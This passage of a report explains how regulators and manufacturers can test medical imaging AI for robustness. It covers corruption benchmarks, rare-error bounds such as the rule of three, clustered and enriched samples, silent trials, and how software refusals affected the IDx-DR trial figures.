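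MedMNIST-C (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adds corruptions to images from 12 public datasets covering nine types of image, including chest X-rays, abdominal CT, retinal photographs, tissue slides and breast ultrasound. The team chose the corruptions separately for each dataset. Chest X-rays get four kinds of noise, for example, while skin images get the dark corners that a dermoscope leaves and the characters that some cameras print on the picture. Tissue slides get air bubbles and deposits of stain. Each corruption has five strengths, which the team set for each dataset after reviewing earlier research.

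The score follows ImageNet-C but uses balanced error, which gives every diagnostic class equal weight, however many images it has. The table shows averages over all 12 datasets.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Corruption score (AlexNet = 100, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 |
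| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 |

AlexNet and the transformer scored almost the same on clean images but nine points apart on corrupted ones. DenseNet-121 had the second-highest clean accuracy and the second-lowest corrupted accuracy. This agrees with the chest X-ray tests by Islam and colleagues, in which a transformer was much more stable than DenseNet-121. ResNet-50 did worse than AlexNet, contrary to the results on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training set matters, since some of the medical sets have fewer than 1,000 training images. A network design's good score on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence of how the design will perform in a medical product.

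*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced MediMeta-C, which covers microscope images of blood cells, breast images, chest X-rays, and photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. It applies the same seven corruptions to each, at five strengths: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, brightness, contrast and pixelation. Ouaari and colleagues used it to test 16 models as judges of image quality and did not report diagnostic accuracy. Changes in brightness lowered the models' ratings by only 0.8% on average, but pixelation lowered them by up to 34.4%, for the cross-sectional retinal scans. The models disagreed even about clean images, with average ratings from 1.5 to 4.0 out of 5, so a quality threshold chosen for one model would not suit another.

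### How a benchmark score hides rare failures

The mCE is an average over images, then strengths, then corruptions, and MedMNIST-C also averages over datasets. If a classifier fails on an extra 1% of images at one strength of one corruption, and nothing else changes, its average error over ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption and strength rises by 1%/75, or about 0.013 percentage points.

Dividing by the baseline also weights errors unequally, for reasons unrelated to patients. In the invented example above, an extra error under blur raises the score 38% more than one under noise (220/160 = 1.38), only because the baseline made fewer errors under blur.

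Some image corruptions can do far more damage than others. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, tested two networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, U-Net and the more complex Attention U-Net, using 60 simulated patients and eight corruptions. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the network's outline matches the true one and 0 when the two don't overlap. Attention U-Net scored 0.990 on clean scans, 0.986 under mild noise and 0.089 under severe noise. At the middle strength, it did better than U-Net on seven of the eight corruptions. But the most damaging corruption at that strength was a change in contrast, which cut Attention U-Net's score by 75.6% and U-Net's by 60.2%. A buyer who counted how many corruptions each network handled better would therefore choose the one with the worse result on the most damaging corruption.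 The simulated scans are easier than real ones, so these scores are weak evidence of accuracy in a hospital.

How scores are weighted can change which model ranks first. In MedQ-Deg, InternVL3 leads when every question counts equally. When the benchmark's six skills count equally instead, GPT-5 leads, averaging 64.5% on degraded images to InternVL3's 39.3%. Much of this gap comes from questions about treatment, on which GPT-5 scored 78.8% and InternVL3 7.7%. Those questions make up less than 1% of the benchmark, so they barely affect the average over all questions.

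Manufacturers and researchers may also report robustness as a small change in accuracy. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* describes a classifier for cross-sectional retinal scans whose accuracy was 98.39% on clean images and changed by at most about 0.36 percentage points under noise, blur or changed brightness. This result is reassuring about average performance, but accuracy reflects only the net change in the number of correct answers.

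### Training on the listed corruptions

Once a list of corruptions is public, developers can add the same corruptions to their training images. Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much this helps by training a small network, ResNet-18, in several ways and comparing its average AUC on the corrupted test sets. Without any altered training images, the AUC was 0.841. Training on MedMNIST-C's corruptions raised it by 0.092, but the gain fell to 0.040 when the team left the category of corruption being tested (such as all kinds of noise) out of training. RandAugment, a general method that alters training images without using medical knowledge, raised the AUC by 0.039.

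So more than half the gain depended on knowing what kind of corruption the test would contain. On microscope images of tissue, nearly all of it did, and the gain fell from 0.093 to 0.009 without that knowledge. The remaining gain is real, and a manufacturer should train on the degradations that its customers' scanners produce. But as with the networks trained on one kind of noise, a good score on familiar corruptions is weak evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar ones.

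An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), forbids training on any of its 75 combinations of corruption and strength. A regulator can't check compliance from the score and would have to inspect the training records. Developers can also benefit from the test conditions without retraining. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) used a batch of 32 images with the same corruption and strength to recalculate some of the network's internal averages before testing it on that corruption. A hospital scans patients one at a time, with different faults in different images, so it wouldn't have such a batch ready.

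New corruptions help, at least until developers learn them. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes later sets of corruptions for everyday photographs, including one designed to look different from those in ImageNet-C. Withholding the diagnoses, as Maron and colleagues do, stops developers from tuning a network to the answers but doesn't hide the corruptions. A regulator would therefore also need some secret corruptions, as in the protocol for the chest X-ray tool, and would have to replace them regularly.

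### Small images and missing evidence

MedMNIST-C uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks. If a chest X-ray covers an area 40 cm wide, each pixel covers about 1.8 mm. A hairline fracture or the thin white line of a small pneumothorax may disappear at that resolution, before anyone adds a corruption. Digital X-ray machines typically record images with thousands of pixels on each side, and some products analyse them at a much higher resolution than MedMNIST-C uses.

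The corruption strengths also don't transfer between image sizes. A two-pixel blur spans 3.6 mm on a 224-pixel chest X-ray but only 0.36 mm on a 2,240-pixel one. A manufacturer that wants to use the benchmark's corruptions on full-size images has to redefine their strengths in millimetres or units of X-ray dose.

A strong corruption can also destroy the evidence of disease, as blur did with microcalcifications in the mammogram study by Makino and colleagues. If a benchmark still labels such an image "cancer", a classifier that finds nothing is marked wrong, even though any radiologist would also have found nothing. A classifier that relies on an irrelevant clue can even get credit. Heavy blur might hide a collapsed lung but not the chest drain beside it, so a network that detects drains would appear more robust than one that detects the collapse itself.

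MedQ-Deg deals with this best, because radiologists chose the corruption strengths and discarded images that no longer contained the answer. Di Salvo and colleagues do not report such a check. Its absence matters less for mild corruptions, and reporting each strength separately partly solves the problem, because readers can then disregard results for the strongest corruptions.

Liu, Ning and colleagues tested whether the artificial corruptions resemble real faults, using 2,000 questions on clinical images with real degradation. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the artificially corrupted images, with a few swaps between neighbours. This is good evidence that the benchmark separates better models from worse ones, but it doesn't show that the error rates match or that the same kinds of image cause the errors.

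### Measures of the worst results

A benchmark can report its worst results as well as the average, usually without any new images. The worst-corruption error is the highest error rate on any single corruption, and the worst-subgroup error is the highest in any labelled subgroup. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, applies ten kinds of alteration in small steps and measures the flip rate, which is how often the network's answer changes. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) explains that the final score divides each flip rate by AlexNet's and averages the results, so it is still an average. For a medical product, the share of patients whose result changes on at least one altered but readable copy of their image would be easier to interpret.

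The following example compares two invented classifiers on 1,000 X-rays and on copies of them with four different corruptions, all mild enough that the X-rays remain readable. Both classifiers misread the same 20 originals and every copy of those 20. All their other errors are on copies of originals they read correctly.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with noise | 60 | 40 |
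| Errors with blur | 60 | 40 |
| Errors with altered contrast | 60 | 40 |
| Errors with compression | 60 | 120 |
| Mean error over the 4,000 copies | 6% | 6% |
| Worst-corruption error | 6% | 12% |
| X-rays whose result flips at least once | 160 (16%) | 100 (10%) |

If the baseline makes 100 errors with each corruption, both classifiers have an mCE of 60%. Classifier A has the lower worst-corruption error, but classifier B has the lower flip rate. Each corruption adds 40 new errors to A's original 20, on a different 40 X-rays each time, so 4 × 40 = 160 X-rays flip. B makes 20 new errors with each of the first three corruptions, always on the same 20 X-rays. Compression flips those 20 and 80 others, so 100 X-rays flip in total.

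A clinic that compresses its images heavily should buy A, and a clinic that keeps the original files should probably buy B. Neither clinic could make this choice from the mean alone. The two measures also point to different remedies, since B's manufacturer could concentrate on compression, whereas A's has a more general weakness to fix.

Calculating the share of confident errors requires the classifier's scores as well as its results. A tester might count diseased images that score below 0.05 when the operating point is 0.5. For vision-language models, the equivalent would be the share of questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Testers could calculate this share from MedQ-Deg's repeated answers, and it would be more informative about dangerous errors than the average calibration shift.

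Chance tends to make the worst of several results look worse than it is, just as it inflates the best score among several copies of a network. If a classifier's true error rate were 6% on each of 15 corruptions, and the tester used 200 separate images for each, the worst measured error rate would typically be about 9%. A manufacturer with a poor worst-case result should therefore repeat that part of the test on new images before trying to explain the failure.

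### Uses and limits for a regulator

A benchmark is useful to a regulator mainly because it costs little to run and is repeatable. It can show that a classifier is unusually sensitive to compression, or that a software update has made it less stable, before anyone recruits a radiologist. It can also help the regulator choose the alterations for a full stress test of the product. However, *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research teams have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so for fair comparisons a regulator would need to standardize the software and the baseline figures as well as the images.

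A benchmark can't estimate how often a product will fail in hospitals. ImageNet-C has the same number of images for each corruption at each strength, whereas a hospital might see mild noise every day and severe blur once a month. Some definitions of probabilistic robustness weight results by local frequency, but this requires data on how often each fault occurs. Most benchmarks also test bare networks that researchers trained for the purpose. A commercial product may have its own image processing, an operating point chosen for one disease and a check that rejects poor images, and any of these could change the result.

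A passing score would therefore be poor grounds for approval, but a bad score is a good reason to ask the manufacturer for an explanation. Benchmarks would be more useful for finding implausible errors if they included clinicians' readings of every corrupted image. Clinicians would have to read the images only once for all products, as with the readability study for the chest X-ray protocol.

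## How many images it takes to bound a rare error

To show that a product rarely makes implausible errors, a manufacturer has to run it on images from many patients and count the errors. Even if the count is zero, the true error rate may be well above zero. How high it could be depends mainly on the number of patients.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier gives a wrong result on a share p of all images, and each test image comes from a different, randomly chosen patient. The chance that it gets one image right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets n images right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still get 200 images in a row right about 13% of the time, so a perfect score on 200 images is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

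(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies also use it to put an upper limit on the possible risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

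| Images without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Wrong results a year at that limit, if a service reads a million images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The Adelaide reader study used 400 images, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with 7,500 wrong results a year in a service of this size.

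The limit applies only to the kind of image counted. For missed disease, n is the number of diseased patients. If 1% of patients have the disease, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 consecutive patients to get 3,000 diseased ones. If 60 of 3,000 test images came from one model of scanner, a perfect score would leave an upper limit of 5% on the error rate for that model.

A manufacturer that plans for exactly 3,000 images also takes a risk, because a single error would put the upper limit above 1 in 1,000. A product with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would make no errors on 3,000 images only 74% of the time. The manufacturer could instead use about 6,300 images and allow up to two errors, which gives the same upper limit. The product would then pass about 97% of the time.

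### Intervals when the test finds errors

An exact interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. In the Adelaide study, the classifier got three of the six abnormal hips wrong. The lower end of the interval is about 12%, the error rate at which three or more errors in six would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper end is about 88%, the rate at which three or fewer errors would have a 2.5% chance. If the classifier had got 50 of 100 such hips wrong, the interval would be about 40% to 60%.

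When a condition is rare, even one false positive in thousands of tests can mean that most positive results are wrong. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test finds every case and never gives a false positive, all its positive results are correct. If it gives one false positive in 13,000 people, only 4.9% of its positive results are correct. By the rule of three, a perfect record in 13,000 healthy people is consistent with as many as three false positives per 13,000, and at that rate only about 1.7% of positive results would be correct.

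Some statisticians object to relying on upper limits at all. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that using these pessimistic figures to be cautious may backfire in later calculations. For instance, a hospital that compared products by their upper limits would tend to reject the one tested on fewer images, even if it was better. They recommend a Bayesian analysis, which starts with how likely each error rate seemed before the test (the prior) and updates this with the results.

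When a test finds no errors, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after 200 images without an error is about 0.5%, or 5,000 wrong results in a million. Another common "neutral" prior, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, halves that to 2,500. The paper therefore favors priors based on real information about the problem.

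This is good advice for a hospital estimating how many errors to expect. It is less suitable for approval, because the manufacturer would probably supply the information. An earlier version's performance would be an obvious choice, but retraining can change how a network behaves on difficult images without changing its average accuracy. A regulator that uses the upper limit doesn't have to decide whether the earlier results still apply, but it will sometimes delay a good product.

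### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand patients

The rule of three assumes that the results are independent. Altered copies of one X-ray are not, since they all show the same patient, and a classifier that reads the original correctly will probably read most of the copies correctly too. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

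N is the total number of images, and m is the number in each cluster, such as copies of one X-ray or images of one hospital's patients. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if results within a cluster are always the same. For a thousand copies of one X-ray and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 500.5, so the copies count as about two patients. If ρ is 1, they count as one, and *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring more than one member of the cluster then has no advantage.

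The table shows four ways to collect 3,000 images.

| Images | ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 3,000 unrelated patients | 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One from each of 100 patients at each of 30 hospitals | 0.03 | 756 | 0.4% |
| Ten copies for each of 300 patients | 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| A hundred copies for each of 30 patients | 0.5 | 59 | 5% |

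The value of 0.03 comes from *Social support systems as determinants of self-management and quality of life*, the plan for a study of people with diabetes, in which 1,800 patients in clusters of 100 counted as about 450 independent patients. The value of 0.5 is only illustrative. A manufacturer would have trouble finding the right value, because if the classifier makes no errors, all the results are identical and the test contains no information about ρ. The safest solution is to count each patient once, however many copies the tester made.

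Ordinary test sets have the same problem in a milder form. The 4,577 hips in the main Adelaide test set came from 2,449 patients, because most patients' images show both hips. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) advises investigators to examine correlations between observations from the same patient, and to allow for them in the analysis, whenever several observations per patient matter to the clinical decision.

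Hospitals are the most important clusters for implausible errors, because a fault may depend on one scanner or one way of processing images. A manufacturer that tests at ten randomly chosen hospitals and finds the fault at none of them can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 26% of hospitals. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals wouldn't lower that figure.

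### Enriched samples

If errors mostly occur on poor images, a random sample wastes much of the testers' effort on good ones. An enriched sample includes a higher proportion of difficult images than a clinic would see. The testers then weight the results for each kind of image by its share in clinical practice to estimate the overall error rate.

Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays are poor quality, and the software makes implausible errors on 1% of those and on none of the others. A random sample of 3,000 X-rays would include about 60 poor ones, and the test would find no implausible errors about 55% of the time. An enriched sample of the same size might have 1,500 poor X-rays and 1,500 others.

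| Kind of X-ray | True share | Tested | Errors | Error rate | Errors per million X-rays in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 2% | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | 200 |
| Ordinary | 98% | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 3,000 | 15 | 0.02% after weighting | 200 |

Without the weighting, 15 errors in 3,000 would give a rate of 5,000 errors per million, 25 times too high. But the weighted figure is accurate only if the estimated share of poor X-rays is accurate. If 6% of the hospital's X-rays were actually poor, the correct figure would be 600 per million, and no amount of further testing on the same two kinds of image would reveal the mistake. The share also varies between hospitals, so a manufacturer should publish the two error rates separately and let each hospital apply its own share.

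An enriched sample is an efficient way to measure a known weakness, but it can't show that the product is safe on everything else. The software made no errors on 1,500 ordinary X-rays, but by the rule of three, its error rate on them could still be as high as 0.2%. Since ordinary X-rays make up 98% of the total, that could mean another 1,960 errors per million X-rays, almost ten times as many as the test found on poor images. Lowering this limit to 100 per million would take about 29,400 ordinary X-rays with no errors.

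For *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, a Dutch team applied the method to 7,926 hospital patient records, in a sample that over-represented university hospitals and patients who had died. They found 744 adverse events, or about 9.4 per 100 records. After weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, they estimated that surgical adverse events occurred in 3.6% of admissions and other adverse events in 2.1%.

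### Probabilistic robustness

The probabilistic robustness of a classifier on an image is the chance that a random alteration leaves the result correct:

PR(x) = Pr( f(x + δ) = y )

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, f is the classifier and δ is an alteration drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as blur of up to 1 mm with every amount equally likely. The simplest way to estimate the probability that the classifier is still correct after an alteration is to make many random alterations and count the correct results.

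When failures are very rare, counting them takes too long. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting to estimate their probability faster. The program starts with random alterations of an image, keeps those that bring the classifier closest to a wrong result, varies them randomly and repeats. If a tenth of the alterations get through each of four stages, the chance of failure is about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't reduce the number of patients needed, because each calculation covers alterations of only one image.

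The 2026 study *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applied the measure to PathMNIST, the bowel tissue dataset in the MedMNIST collection. PathMNIST has 107,180 images in nine classes, including 7,180 images for testing. The researchers tested two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with six kinds of image corruption. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 90.7% and an AUC of 0.985 on clean images.

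| Corruption | Probabilistic robustness, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic robustness, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brightness, raised | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Brightness, lowered | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Both networks were also relatively robust to pixelation and changes in staining. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust.

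The researchers compare these figures with the accuracy on clean images (90.7%), which understates the damage. They followed the protocol in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which averages only over images that the network classified correctly before the alteration, so the starting point is 100%. Motion blur therefore turned about 60% of ResNet-18's correct answers into wrong ones. The study doesn't state how strong the corruptions were or how many random alterations the team made of each image, and no pathologists read the results. The figures are a good reason to test tissue classifiers for motion blur first, but they can't be converted into an error rate for a laboratory.

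Leaving out images that the network got wrong before noise was added can also make a worse classifier look better. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on small everyday pictures, with random noise that shifted each pixel by up to a set fraction of its range.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 94.9% | 83.8% |
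| Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Correct both before and after that noise | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.12 | 47.1% | 94.9% |
| Correct both before and after that noise | 44.6% | 79.5% |

The third and fifth rows come from multiplying accuracy by robustness. Under mild noise, the adversarially trained network was more robust but gave fewer correct answers, and under strong noise it was better on both measures. A hospital would need to know how noisy its images were before it could choose between them. (Geirhos and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to degradation, but their tests included changes such as rotation, which are quite unlike small shifts in pixel values.)

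A network with a high average can still fail often on a few pictures. With noise up to 0.03, the standard network averaged 97.6%, but on about 5% of pictures, more than one random alteration in ten led to a wrong answer. Patients with such unstable results might get a different answer from a repeat scan.

### Automated searches and synthetic images

A developer can also use a program to search for failures, either by adjusting an image until the result changes or by generating synthetic images of unusual cases. Such a search can take an afternoon to find a fault that a hospital might not see for years. One confirmed failure on a realistic image proves that the fault exists, but the search doesn't measure how often it occurs.

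In an extreme example from *PRBench*, deliberate attacks reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0.0%, so a search could find an alteration that made the network wrong on essentially every picture. But mild random noise left 97.6% of its correct answers unchanged.

If a search program produces 1,000 images and the classifier fails on 300, the 30% mostly reflects how well the program searches. A failure rate on synthetic images similarly depends on the program that generates them, which determines how common each feature is. It may produce a rare bone disease in every tenth image, or never produce one that was absent from its training data. It may also draw anatomy that no patient has, so clinicians need to check the images before anyone counts the failures. The rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because the images weren't a random sample of patients.

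Multi-level splitting is a partial exception. It tracks the probability of each step, so it can estimate how often an error occurs, but only for the distribution of alterations that the tester chose.

A developer can learn how often an error really occurs by looking in patients' images for the feature that triggers it. Suppose a search suggests that a classifier misses a collapsed lung when a pacemaker wire runs along the lung's edge. The developer could then check 80,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs and might find such a wire in 40 of them, or 0.05%. If the classifier misses ten of those 40, this fault accounts for about 125 missed cases per million collapsed lungs.

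### Using hospital archives

Manufacturers may object that tests on 30,000 images are impractical, which is true of reader studies. The hospital's archive held 64,858 pelvic X-ray studies, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues chose 400 images because they could not reasonably expect the clinicians reading them to review more.

Clinicians don't have to read every image to count implausible errors, though. A manufacturer could run its software on 30,000 archived images and compare the results with the original radiologists' reports. If the two disagreed on 2.5%, one radiologist could review those 750 images and pick out any that looked easy. If there were 100, a panel of ten could then read them, mixed with 100 that the software got right, which would take 2,000 readings. Including the first radiologist's 750, the total would be 2,750 readings, about half of the 5,200 that 13 clinicians made in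 the Adelaide reader study.

Old reports contain mistakes, but they are better suited to finding implausible errors than to measuring accuracy. If the software makes an implausible error, almost all clinicians would read the image correctly. The radiologist who wrote the report probably did too, so the report would differ from the software's output. If both are wrong, the case was probably difficult. If only the report is wrong, the panel can clear the software.

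But archives have gaps. Developers often train the software on most of the images from the hospital they work with, as in Adelaide, where only 4,577 of 50,363 usable hips were left for the main test set. Those included 640 fractures, so even if the classifier had made no implausible misses among them, the upper limit on the rate of such misses would have been about 0.5% of fractures. Archives also contain few images from new scanners, and they lack any blurred images that radiographers deleted and retook, which would have been more useful for testing than their replacements.

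### Silent running

Silent trials fill some of these gaps. The software processes new images as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its results, so it can't affect patients' care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that this tests the software on the real mix of patients and ways of taking images, which older data may not capture. Randomised trials can measure whether patients benefit, but they are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends first using silent trials to study how a model behaves under natural variation.

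Hospitals already test imaging AI silently, with its results hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. An NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began this way, and the team reviewed the results afterwards. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no higher level of published evidence than a prospective silent study for at least two products that read eye images, SELENA+ and Medios AI.

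Silent trials are still far from standardised. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* considers them neglected compared with laboratory development and formal clinical studies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the review found a lack of clear guidelines and huge variation in how teams run the trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, reached much the same conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance and safety a major gap. A regulator that accepted silent trials as evidence would therefore have to specify how to run them, including who checks the disagreements and how soon.

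How many cases a silent trial can collect depends on what the software does. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay for children with heart conditions collected only 1,052 admissions in six months (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). Imaging trials can collect cases much faster. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would supply 30,000 in under four months. But if 1% of its X-rays showed the disease, it would need three years to supply 3,000 diseased cases.

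Several hospitals could share the work, and the number of hospitals matters more than the total number of images. Suppose ten hospitals run the software on 100,000 images each, and the correlation between results within a hospital is only 0.001. The million images have an effective sample size of about 9,900, so a trial without errors would give an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 3,300. With the same correlation, if 100 hospitals ran it on 10,000 images each, the effective sample size would be about 91,000 and the limit about 1 in 30,000.

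## Refusing poor images and relying on the clinician to catch mistakes

Even a silent trial of a million images may not rule out an error rate of about 30 wrong results per million, so manufacturers also cite two safeguards that operate once the software is in use. The software can decline an image it would probably get wrong, which is called abstention, or a clinician can notice the mistake. Either safeguard can fail on the images where it matters most, and a manufacturer can test both before sale.

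### How software declines an image

An image quality check runs before the classifier and determines whether the image is good enough to score. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the one in IDx-DR, the retinal product that works without a clinician. The check has separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the photograph covers the right part of the retina. It takes seconds and indicates whether the problem is the framing or the image quality, so the operator can retake the photograph while the patient is still in the chair.

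Developers can also train a network to recognise poor images. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (2021) reports one such network's results on 200,136 retinal photographs. The network's AUC for overall quality was 0.934. It did best at detecting photographs of the wrong area (0.968) and worst at detecting a lack of clarity (0.920).

A quality check can also accept images it should refuse. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study at a health centre in Moga, India, human graders could not grade 50 of 686 eyes. The software rejected only four of those 50. Cataract, which clouds the view of the retina, affected 21 of the 50 but none of the eyes the software rejected. A tester therefore needs specialists' judgements of which images are readable, because a low refusal rate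 could mean either good photographs or a lax check.

Software can also refuse images that are unlike those it was trained on, even if their quality is good. A sharp X-ray of a knee would pass a quality check in a hip fracture product, but the classifier's score for it would be meaningless. One common method uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final score. The developer stores these lists for the training images, and the software refuses any new image whose list is too far from their average, for example farther than 99% of the training lists are. This should work for a knee, but it is less dependable for an unusual disease in an otherwise ordinary picture, because the network may have learned to ignore the features that make the case unusual. The displaced fracture that the Adelaide classifier missed resembled an intact bone, so it might have passed this check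 too. Testers should include both images of the wrong body part and images of unusual disease, and report the refusal rate for each.

With a confidence threshold, the software refuses images that score close to the operating point. If the operating point is 0.5, it might refuse everything between 0.3 and 0.7. This removes many borderline errors but not confident ones, such as a fracture scored 0.01. Training a network to decline difficult cases may not fix this either, since it didn't help the melanoma classifiers that Young and colleagues tested.

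A more elaborate method runs the network many times with random parts of it switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal ran their network this way 30 times per slice on simulated brain scans. They checked whether slices with a badly wrong tumour outline had higher uncertainty than the others.

| Degradation, at the middle strength | Chance that a failed slice had higher uncertainty than a successful one |
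|---|---|
| Changed contrast | 99% |
| Noise | 84% |
| Missing patches | 29% |
| Motion blur | 25% |
| Low resolution | 16% |
| Defocus | 11% |

Guessing would give 50%. Under blur, the failed slices usually had lower uncertainty than the successful ones, so a threshold would have refused good outlines and accepted bad ones. The milder degradations caused few failures, so their figures are imprecise, and real scans may behave differently. But a manufacturer that tested its threshold only on noisy images could easily miss a reversal like this.

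### Coverage and the errors that remain

Two figures describe a refusal rule, and neither means much without the other:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

accepted-case error = wrong results among accepted cases / accepted cases

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 1,000 have eye disease. Without a refusal rule, the software misses disease in 100 people and raises 300 false alarms, so its error rate is 4%. The manufacturer then adds a rule that refuses 2,000 people, including 300 with disease. Among the 8,000 it accepts, the software misses disease in 40 and raises 120 false alarms. The error rate among accepted cases is 160/8,000, or 2%, and coverage is 80%.

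The clinic sends the 2,000 refused patients to an eye specialist, who we can assume finds all the disease. The benefit depends on how many of them go.

| | No refusal rule | Rule, and every refused patient attends | Rule, and 30% don't attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted-case error | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Diseased patients the software misses | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Diseased patients refused and never examined | 0 | 0 | 90 |
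| Total with undetected disease | 100 | 40 | 130 |

The rule prevents 60 misses but sends 300 diseased patients elsewhere, so it finds more disease only if fewer than 20% of those patients don't go. The error rate on accepted cases is 2% in both columns with the rule, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Refusing poor images can halve the error rate without removing any implausible errors. If five of the 400 original errors were confident, absurd mistakes on sharp images, the rule might remove 240 borderline errors and leave all five. Testers should count the implausible errors separately, before and after refusal.

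### Unreadable images in the IDx-DR trial

The manufacturer-funded trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. Existing staff, with no experience of eye photography, took the pictures after four hours' training. If the software rejected the pictures, they could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. A separate team of expert photographers took better images with another camera, and specialists graded those for the reference standard.

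Of the 852 people with complete specialist gradings, 33 still received an "insufficient quality" result from IDx-DR after all the permitted attempts. Abràmoff and colleagues left these 33 out of sensitivity and specificity and reported them under a separate measure, imageability, which was 96.1% (819/852). They also reported that ten of the 33 had the disease, so readers can recalculate sensitivity and specificity with the refused patients included.

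| How refused patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| As positive, if all of them see a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| As negative, if none of them does | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

(The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, include statistical adjustments, mainly because the investigators had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients.)

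The refusals do little harm if every refused patient sees a specialist. If none of them does, sensitivity falls below the trial's goal of 85%, though it stays above the 75% that the trial was designed to rule out. The paper's worst-case analysis, which puts sensitivity at 80.7%, covers the 40 people without a complete reference grading but not the 33 whom the software refused.

With so few refusals, the choice of method changes the result by only a few points. But the refusal rate depended on the trial's protocol. The software gave a result for 23.6% of patients only after they had received eye drops.

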